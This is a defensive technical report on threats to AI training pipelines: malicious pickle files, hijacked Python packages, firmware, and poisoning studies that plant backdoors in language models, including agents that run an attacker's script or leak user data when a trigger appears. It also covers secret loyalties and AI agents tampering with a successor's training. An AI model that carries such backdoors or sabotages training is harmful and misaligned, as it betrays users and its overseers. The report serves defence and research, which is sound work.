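# Securing AI Training Pipelines Against Malicious Artifacts: Isolation and Monitoring

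## What is a training pipeline, and where does outside material enter it?

A training pipeline is the series of steps an organisation uses to turn data, code and existing models into a new AI model, from collecting data to releasing the trained model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, first so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and later so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

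Every step in the pipeline reads and writes artifacts, such as datasets, model files, software packages and container images. Much of this material is external input, which comes from sources the operator does not control. A malicious artifact is one that somebody has made or altered to run an attacker's code or change what a model learns. Securing a pipeline largely means deciding which outside artifacts to admit and limiting the damage when a malicious one gets through.

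### One model from collection to release

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace how a model was made from beginning to end. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) provides that much detail for a model with 16 billion weights, trained from scratch on AMD processors.

The team first collected text from datasets that other organisations had already assembled, among them Nemotron-CC-v2, a set of web pages from the chip maker NVIDIA, and separate sets for mathematics and program code. This step copies published files to local storage. Before the download, the people who wrote the underlying pages, the dataset's publisher and the site that hosts it can all change the data. Afterwards, anyone who can write to the organisation's storage can change it.

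Preprocessing turns the raw copy into the version the model will train on. Scripts remove duplicates and unwanted text, and a tokenizer cuts the rest into tokens. Instella-MoE's tokenizer came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Whoever maintains the scripts, or the libraries they call, can change the result. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one precaution taken by a Swiss public project that builds open models. The team froze its list of datasets before each pre-training stage, because a change midway would have shifted the sampling plan and silently repeated or skipped documents. The purpose was reliability, but a frozen list also makes a late addition easier to spot.

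Pre-training is the longest stage. The training program reads a batch of tokens, predicts each next token, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. Instella-MoE processed 7.1 trillion tokens in this stage. The program writes logs and, at intervals, a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Two shorter stages followed. The first used about 100 billion tokens of mostly science and reasoning text, in three variants whose checkpoints the team then averaged. The second used about 214 billion tokens to extend the model's maximum input from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. Engineers who can launch jobs or edit their settings can change the resulting model, and so can any software that runs inside the job. Because each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, someone who can swap that file can replace everything the model has learned so far.

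Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, about 2.9 million of them here. Liu and colleagues used other models to help choose 512,000 examples for a final round. A judge model marked the wrong answers of the model being trained and described what training data would help. A larger model turned those descriptions into search queries, which were used to find matching examples in a pool. The model then trained on 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, written by two models from the Chinese Qwen family. These steps read example files and write new checkpoints. The publishers of the examples can change them, and the developers of the models that wrote or selected the examples can do so indirectly.

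In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The setting in which the model acts and earns its reward is called an RL environment. Some environments give the model a computer or a website to operate. Instella-MoE's consisted only of 29,800 prompts with instructions that a program can check. During its training, one group of processors generated answers while another updated the weights and sent the new version back after every update. This stage therefore reads prompts, scoring code and current weights, and writes answers, scores and new weights, in one loop. Whoever controls the prompts, the scoring code or the environment influences what the model learns. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, accordingly lists reward functions (the rules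 that assign the scores) among the assets to version and put under access control.

Validation reads a checkpoint and a set of tests and writes scores, and the decision to release the model depends on those scores. Anyone who can edit the tests or the evaluation software can change the result without touching the model. The Apertus team had a harmless version of this problem when its conversion program dropped a position-embedding setting without warning, and the converted checkpoints scored worse than the originals.

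The release stage reads the approved checkpoint and writes a package of files. As OWASP points out, a model needs its tokenizer, vocabulary, configuration and inference code as well as its weights, and a change to any of these can alter the model's behavior. Release engineers and the hosting platform could make such a change. Once the package is public, it becomes an external input to other people's pipelines.

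### What comes from outside

Commercial developers reveal less, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with enforcement since 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 such summaries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the company's own web crawler, the public archive Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub, the model and dataset platform Hugging Face, licensed and private collections, feedback and chats from users who allow it, and synthetic data (material generated by AI models). For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as also naming data-labelling services and paid contractors.

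Training pipelines differ in whether they start from an existing model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Apertus 1.5 continued from the team's own Apertus 1.0 checkpoints, and many smaller developers start from a checkpoint that someone else published. Outside material also enters with the hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance it released with agencies from seven other countries, points to the drivers and firmware of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which training runs.

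| External input | Example | Who can change it before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped text and images | Web pages in Common Crawl | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
| Purchased and human-labelled data | Licensed collections, contractors' answers | The vendor, its staff and its subcontractors |
| Synthetic data | Qwen answers in Instella-MoE's preference pairs | The developer of the generating model, or someone who has tampered with that model |
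| User feedback | Ratings and shared chats | Any user of the product |
| Base checkpoints | A downloaded model that a company fine-tunes | The publisher and the hosting platform |
| Software packages | Miles, the open-source program behind Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning | Its maintainers, and those of every package it depends on |
| Container images | A bundle of system libraries and programs that starts on each machine | The image's publisher and the registry that stores it |
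| RL environments | Prompts with automatic checks, or a simulated website | The environment's author, and on a live website its owner and visitors |
| Hardware firmware | Built-in software of an accelerator | The manufacturer and its suppliers |

A training team needs real data in its development environment, whereas an ordinary software team usually tests its program on invented data. Outside software therefore runs alongside the real data, and OWASP warns that a malicious component could reach the training set or the model's parameters. A malicious package can thus corrupt a dataset that was clean when it arrived.

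### Why integrity is the concern

Information security has three classic goals. Confidentiality means that secrets, such as model weights, don't leak. Availability means that systems work when people need them. Integrity means that nobody has secretly or improperly changed the data, the code or the model.

All three matter to an AI company, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has had the least attention. Outages cost revenue, so companies have a commercial reason to maintain availability, and the think tank RAND has published a framework for defending model weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, finds that existing security practice covers many risks to AI data, but that access controls and encryption do not adequately deal with poisoned training data. This is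 because a poisoned web page enters through a channel that the developer opened on purpose, and encryption then protects it along with the rest of the data.

The Apertus project had several data integrity failures with no attacker involved. Team members kept parts of the training data in their own temporary folders, and no master list recorded all of them. As a result, the first run started without the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The team discarded its first run of the smaller model because of this omission and a badly chosen learning rate. A faulty script later removed a whole dataset because of one flagged sample, but staff noticed before training. Image captions from an outside dataset also still contained fragments of the instructions used to generate them. The captions passed the aggregate checks, and the trained model occasionally repeated the fragments.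 Xu and colleagues discovered this by inspecting the output of checkpoints. An attacker using the same route to influence the weights would try to hide the material from ordinary inspection.

Such a change is hard to find or remove afterwards because training on a poisoned document slightly adjusts a great many weights, on top of the adjustments from every other document. Comparing two checkpoints shows only that billions of numbers have changed, as they would in any normal training. In ordinary software, a reviewer can compare two versions, read the lines that differ and delete the malicious ones.

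Crude tampering with the weights is easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern and that adding random noise causes a sudden jump in error. If someone swaps a finished model for another, the swap can be detected by checking the model's hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. This check doesn't work during training, because every update alters the weights and so there is no fixed value to compare against.

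### Running code and teaching behaviour

Some malicious artifacts run code on the pipeline's machines. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024, and users who installed it unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. A model file can also run code if its format allows this during deserialization, when a program rebuilds objects from a saved file.

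Other artifacts can do harm through what the model learns from them. Planting or altering training data to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning, and it requires no malicious program. Banerjee and Aarne cite the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from, so that users could later bypass its safety guardrails. Disconnecting a machine from the internet can keep malicious code from sending anything out, but it doesn't stop the machine from training a model on a poisoned file.

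Attackers may also have different aims for the model. Model sabotage makes it less capable or more expensive to run, which benchmarks tend to reveal. Model subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. This may be a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. It may also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a situation. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see that behaviour. The gravest form of subversion that Banerjee and Aarne describe is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They placed that danger in the near future. According to the 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, developers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties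 into open-weight models in forms that evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs.

### Who could tamper, and with what

Banerjee and Aarne name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats, and consider nation-states the most likely. Sorting attackers by what they can access is more useful to a defender.

Outsiders can poison training data even if all they can do is publish online. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and a person who buys an expired domain on the list decides what later downloaders receive. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) estimate that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. Attackers can also make bad edits to Wikipedia shortly before its scheduled snapshots, and the agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have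 poisoned up to 6.5% of it. However, outsiders cannot tell whether their text survived filtering or had the desired effect.

Suppliers can alter anything they deliver, such as a labelled dataset, a package or a checkpoint, and the buyer already trusts them. Intruders, typically working for a state, break in using a stolen account and get whatever access it has. If that includes the filtering software, they can study it and write poisoned data that gets past it. Insiders already have such access and know where the monitoring has gaps. Senior executives may be able to override controls, while junior engineers handle data and weights daily with less scrutiny.

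The newest case is an AI system inside the pipeline. Companies use models to write code and automate research, so a model with goals of its own, or one that an attacker has subverted, could tamper with the training of its successor. A model that helps select training data could do this directly. Judge and search models helped pick Instella-MoE's fine-tuning examples, so their output decided part of what it learned.

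Outsiders can sometimes poison post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne hold that this takes insider access because most of the data is private. That may be true of the largest companies, but Instella-MoE's fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning data came largely from published datasets, which a supplier can alter. They also mention that users could push a model in some direction by rating its bad answers highly, and NSA, CISA and partner agencies want the same security standards for user feedback as for training data. Ordinary criminals may also have a reason to attack a pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne set them aside because corrupting a model earns little, but the cryptocurrency case suggests that this reasoning applies only to artifacts that a model learns from, since running code on other people's processors can be quite profitable.

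### How an outside artifact gets in

Before copying a new dataset into the training environment, a careful operator puts it in a quarantine zone, an isolated system where staff hold and test outside artifacts. At a promotion gate, a person or program then allows, holds or blocks the artifact before it enters a more trusted zone. Software packages can come from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of outside packages. Training machines then don't need a direct internet connection, and the operator can restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves an environment. A thief would need egress to send out anything stolen.

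Operators need evidence to decide what passes the gate. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone computed the original hash. Provenance is the record of where the artifact came from and what people or programs did to it, and an attestation is a signed statement about how it was made, tied to its hash. To check a dataset's content, operators rely on filters, which they judge by recall, the share of poisoned items a filter catches, and false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. At the scale of pre-training, even a low false positive rate discards a lot of harmless text. One percent of Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens would be 71 billion tokens.

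## How do malicious files and packages run code inside a training environment?

Code from an outside artifact runs when a program on the training machine opens a model file, installs or imports a software package or, in some cases, starts Python. The code has the same access as the program that ran it, so malicious code inside a training job can usually read the dataset, write checkpoints and use the keys on the machine.

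### Loading a pickle file

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual format for checkpoints made with PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a zip archive made up mostly of the weights, stored as raw numbers. It also contains a small pickle file that records how the numbers fit together, such as which ones belong to which layer.

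To load the checkpoint, PyTorch opens the archive and passes the pickle file to the unpickler, a program that carries out the file's instructions one at a time. Some instructions supply a plain value, such as a number or the name of a layer. Others name a function in an installed Python module, and the unpickler imports the module to get the function. Another instruction then calls the function with the values collected so far. In a harmless checkpoint, the function rebuilds an array of weights from the raw numbers. The unpickler returns the finished object, typically a dictionary that matches layer names to weights.

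The call instruction makes pickle dangerous. Python's developers wanted the format to save almost any object, including types that other programmers would define later, so they let the file's author choose which function to call. An attacker can choose one that runs system commands, and the command runs during loading, before the program has an object to inspect. If the file also contains a complete set of working weights, loading succeeds and the user notices nothing. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

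PyTorch's developers responded with a restricted mode, which users select with `weights_only=True`. In this mode, the unpickler checks every function in the file against an approved list and stops if it finds one that isn't listed. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, the mode was meant to admit only simple data such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (arrays of numbers). A file that called a system command would therefore fail to load.

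In April 2025 a security researcher showed that this restriction could fail. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let an attacker run commands through a weights-only load in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier (OSV's *PyTorch*, 2025). According to the researcher's advisory in the same entry, PyTorch's security page had treated weights-only loading as safe, so people used it for files they did not trust. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default.

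An approved list is still much safer than unrestricted loading, but operators now have to check which version enforces it. Research teams often freeze their software versions to repeat experiments exactly, and a team that froze PyTorch at 2.5.1 would still have the flaw even if every script used the recommended setting. Formats that hold only numbers and a description of their layout avoid the unpickler.

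### Code that comes with the model

A model repository usually contains more than weights. If a model has a new architecture, the user's software may not support it, so the publisher includes Python files that define the architecture and a configuration file that names the class to load. If the user allows this code with the `trust_remote_code` setting, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and imports the publisher's Python files, which runs them as ordinary programs. A tokenizer's configuration can name custom code in the same way.

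This route works even if the weights are in a format that cannot run code. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can also change the Python files after the user has reviewed them, unless the user has fixed an exact revision of the repository.

Tokenizer files can be dangerous even if they contain no Python. Many include a chat template, a short piece of code in a template language that formats a conversation as the text the model expects. Software has to execute the template to use it. llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, executed templates without sandboxing them, so a template stored in a model file could run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359).

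Datasets once carried similar risks. Hugging Face's Datasets library ran loading scripts that came with a dataset until its developers removed the feature in 2025.

### How common are malicious models?

Estimates of how common malicious models are differ greatly because researchers count different things. For *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a detection system for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system extracted dataset loading scripts and the instructions inside model files, traced what the code would do, and compared it with known malicious patterns. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, the team found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,700) and nine malicious loading scripts.

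Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's public models, reported much larger numbers in April 2025. Its scans of 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models, or nearly 4% of the repositories if each model had its own. These scanner findings can overstate the number of attacks, because a model file can call an unusual function for a legitimate reason and a single model can produce many findings. The figure of 91 is a better guide to deliberate attacks, although it leaves out any that the detection system missed.

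Neither number measures the chance that a particular pipeline will load a malicious file. Most downloads go to a few well-known models, while an attacker can upload any number of copies that nobody uses.

### Malware hidden in weights

Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. A weight is typically a number of 16 or 32 bits, and the last few bits barely affect its value. An attacker can overwrite those bits across millions of weights with pieces of a program, and the model will work almost as before. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image-recognition model, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. None of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the result.

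Loading model weights that contain a hidden program does not run the program, because the training software treats the weights only as numbers. An attacker still needs a malicious pickle file, loader script or package to extract the program's bits, put them back in order and start it. Hiding malware in weights mainly helps it get past a scanner, and preventing the extraction code from running also stops the hidden program.

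### Installing and importing packages

Training programs depend on packages, which depend on other packages. Developers usually download them from PyPI, the main public index of Python software, using an installer called pip. Some packages include a build script that runs during installation. Others come prebuilt, and their code runs only when a program imports them. A package can also install a startup file that Python processes each time it starts, even if the user is running an unrelated program.

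An attacker first has to get a malicious package onto the machine. Most malware on the Python Package Index (PyPI) arrives in newly created packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and some of these packages have names that are likely misspellings of a popular package's name. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so it is hard for staff to examine each one.

In dependency confusion, someone registers the name of a package that a project keeps on its own index, and users can install the wrong package without mistyping anything. In December 2022, PyTorch's experimental nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own index. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI. PyTorch explained that pip gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the stranger's package on Linux machines between 25 and 30 December. The code ran when a program imported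 the package. It collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, along with SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent these out through encrypted DNS lookups, so blocking web traffic while allowing those lookups would not have stopped it. Its limit of 99,999 bytes per file would have excluded almost any checkpoint, but not training scripts. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator later denied malicious intent and reported deleting the data.

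Taking over a real package makes an attack easier because its users already trust the name and many install updates automatically. This happened to PyTorch Lightning's users in April 2026.

### The PyTorch Lightning compromise

PyTorch Lightning is a framework that handles the routine parts of a training program, such as looping over the data and saving checkpoints, so any malicious code in it runs inside the training job. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The second appeared 13 minutes after the first, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. It contained the same malicious program with small changes to avoid detection.

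Importing the package was enough to start the attack. An altered file that Python runs at import launched a background process, which printed nothing and did not delay the user's program. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes how the process downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from GitHub. It then used Bun to run a file of about 11 megabytes that the attacker had deliberately made hard to read.

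That file searched environment variables and credential files for credentials, and queried the services that issue keys and store secrets on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Sonatype found that it also looked for GitHub tokens, which it could use to publish infected versions of any repository those tokens gave it access to. The malware also tried to download a second program from the attacker's server, so an affected machine could run code that was not in the original file.

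The maintainers did not publish how long the two versions were available, but Costa reports in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that PyPI quarantined them within hours. The maintainers had not established the cause when they last updated their advisory on 12 May. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account. Costa's evidence fits that explanation, because neither version had a matching GitHub release and the attacker had built the package on a different machine from the one used for the legitimate package. This suggests the attacker bypassed the project's build system and uploaded the files directly.

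In their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed either version to assume that the environment was compromised. Users had to replace every API key, access token, SSH key and service-account credential that might have been exposed, because uninstalling the package would have left the attacker with working keys. They also had to rebuild affected systems from a known clean state, return to version 2.6.1 and check their logs.

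GitLab's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. It lists the package as pytorch-lightning, the framework's older name, whereas Snyk identifies the malicious download as lightning, so it is worth searching systems for both names.

### Other hijacked packages

In December 2024 an attacker hijacked Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library. The attacker tampered with stored files that the project's automated build system reused, so that system built and published the first malicious versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces a second round to an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions installed a cryptocurrency miner.

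LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from many companies. A training team might use it to reach the models that write or judge its examples. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. A compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process, had exposed a publishing token. The first version's malicious code ran when a program imported one specific module, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The second version added a start-up file, so the malicious code ran every time Python started.

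Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index and published a breakdown of its timing. PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its developers had pinned their dependencies to exact versions. Pinning protects against a sudden malicious update, but it also keeps old flaws in place, such as the one in PyTorch 2.5.1.

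Attackers can use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out another. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious LiteLLM releases may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Any of these could hold tokens for publishing other packages.

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's second compromise, in October, began in May, when staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file from view but did not revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token with owner-level access to all the company's code on GitHub. Other stolen tokens let the attacker act as two engineers, one to start a release and one to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built,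 signed and published the malicious version on 21 October.

| Compromise | How the attacker got in | What the code did | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Same name on a public index | Copied files and keys | Up to five days |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Tampered build files, then an old token | Mined cryptocurrency | Over 12 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token exposed through a security scanner | Stole credentials | 2 h 32 min by PyPI's count |
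| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Not established by the maintainers | Stole credentials and tried to spread | Hours, according to Costa |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key that staff had not revoked | Stole credentials | About two hours |

Attackers have continued to target packages that AI developers use. In May 2026, they published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package that ran when imported, as LiteLLM told its users. In November, they hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and released two versions in about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

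### Firmware and other components

A server also runs firmware, the built-in software beneath Python and the operating system, in its network cards, storage, management processors and AI accelerators. The security firm Eclypsium examined these components in October 2026 and argued that an attacker who controls any of them could change a model while it is running (summarised in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). One of its examples is a subtle change that makes a model more likely to write code with a particular security weakness. The firm considers the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target.

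Eclypsium's examples are hypothetical attacks on finished models in use, but similar attacks could apply to training, where the same kinds of component hold and move the weights. A change to the weights during training could be saved in the next checkpoint and remain after the operator replaced the machine. Malicious firmware could also survive a reinstall of Python or the operating system, in which case the clean rebuild that Lightning's maintainers recommended would not be enough.

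### What the code can reach

The credentials on a training machine often give access to cloud storage, code repositories, model hubs and other machines in the cluster. After the October attack, LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and access key that their computers could reach, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

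If the training job has permission to write, code inside it can add or remove training examples or overwrite a checkpoint. It may also change the training program in memory, for example by altering how the program measures error. The program's files on disk stay the same, so inspecting them later would not reveal this change.

Checking a machine at startup does not prevent later tampering. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) studies protected computing environments that produce signed evidence of their initial state. An attacker can alter or swap a model's weights after the measurement, and the evidence will still look correct. The paper lists pickle-based loading among the known weaknesses that make such attacks realistic.

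### Theft and tampering

The investigations of the five package compromises above describe stolen credentials, copied files and a cryptocurrency miner, but none reports an altered model or training set. In October, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. Martin reports that this fits a known type of fraud, in which criminals run AI services and leave the account holder with the bill.

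In at least one public case, an insider tampered with training. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the former intern, alleging unauthorised changes to code. The company disputed reports of very large losses and said its commercial models were unaffected. The alleged aim was to disrupt training, which is model sabotage. There is no known public case of a malicious package or model file from outside running code that planted a backdoor in a victim's model.

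This is weak evidence that it has never happened. Lightning's maintainers told users to replace keys, rebuild machines and read logs, and LiteLLM's maintainers gave similar instructions in March. Neither group asked users to examine the checkpoints their machines had written while the malicious version was installed.

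## How do poisoned data and checkpoints change what a model learns?

Data poisoning works through ordinary training. The same process that teaches a model grammar can also teach it a backdoor.

### How a trigger becomes attached to a behaviour

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer in German whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. The attacker adds training examples that pair the name with German answers. At first the model gives German a low probability, so these examples produce a large error, and each training step adjusts the weights to make German more likely after such prompts. Ordinary examples without the name push the weights towards English. The weights can fit both kinds of example only if the choice of language depends on the name. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what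 the attacker chose if the trigger, here the name, appears.

The ordinary examples also preserve the model's normal performance. They correct any tendency to answer in German when the name is absent, so the model does this only when a prompt contains the name. Benchmarks don't contain the trigger name, so the backdoored model scores about as well on them as a clean one.

### How many documents it takes

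*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to measure poisoning this way, which implied that large models were fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained three models for each combination,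 72 in total.

The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

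The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. The model still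 refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar phrase.

It is easy to read too much into the figure of 250. The team chose gibberish, about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, because they could measure it without further training. The pre-trained models did not go through the later stages that produce an assistant, so nobody knows how many of these backdoors would have survived them. When the team continued training the Pythia models on clean text only, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The corpora were also small by current standards. Instella-MoE's corpus, at 7.1 trillion tokens, is about 27 times the size of the largest one.

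### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned only the pre-training data and kept all the later stages clean (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning). The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens.

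In the most successful version of the attack, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of the test prompts. Without the trigger, it almost never did. After pre-training, the poisoned model scored about the same as a clean one on a set of standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%).

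The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 8%. That would still be serious for an agent that thousands of people use all day.

This experiment also used far more poison than the gibberish experiment. The dose was 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. The team then tried 2,500 documents, with a trigger made of rare characters hidden in an unrelated task. Over 32 attempts, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower (0.8%), so these small rates are mostly noise. Still, they suggest that a complex behaviour needs many more than 250 documents to survive later training.

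Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents stating the rule as a fact, in ordinary prose, worked better than imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it (92.7% against 3.2% at the largest size). This makes a defender's work harder, and so does the timing of the backdoor, which was hard to see straight after pre-training because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught that format, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained checkpoint could easily have missed it.

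Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. The success rate in the command experiment rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues got the opposite result after fine-tuning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted a preference for one brand over a rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison moved every model's preference by about 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

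A brand preference and a backdoor are different behaviours, which may explain the disagreement. A brand preference has no trigger and can appear in any conversation, so fine-tuning on ordinary chats has many chances to weaken it. Clean fine-tuning data contains few or no examples of a hidden trigger paired with a harmless response, so it does little to correct a backdoor.

### Three ways to poison an agent

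An attacker who can reach the later stages of training needs much less poisoned data. Many developers build a cheap agent by training it to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model, the teacher, works through tasks on websites or with software tools, and the developer records each step. The developer then fine-tunes the smaller model, the student, on these recordings, called traces.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process at three points. They supplied poisoned traces in a dataset, planted instructions in the teacher's environment, and supplied a base checkpoint that already had a backdoor. Each attack aimed to make the agent send the user's private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared. They tested the agents on simulated customer service with tools (τ-Bench) and on simulated websites (WebArena).

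| Entry point | Success in customer service | Success on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 97% with 100 poisoned traces | 99% with 454 poisoned examples |
| Environment | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 92% with 1,242 poisoned examples |
| Base checkpoint | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

In the dataset attack on the customer service agent, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. A test with few poisoned traces that finds no effect is therefore poor evidence that somewhat more would be harmless. Larger models were not safer, since with 200 poisoned traces the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

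The web agent learned triggers more easily when they read like natural text. With 5% of the data poisoned, one such trigger worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length. Filters that look for strange strings would therefore miss the triggers that work best.

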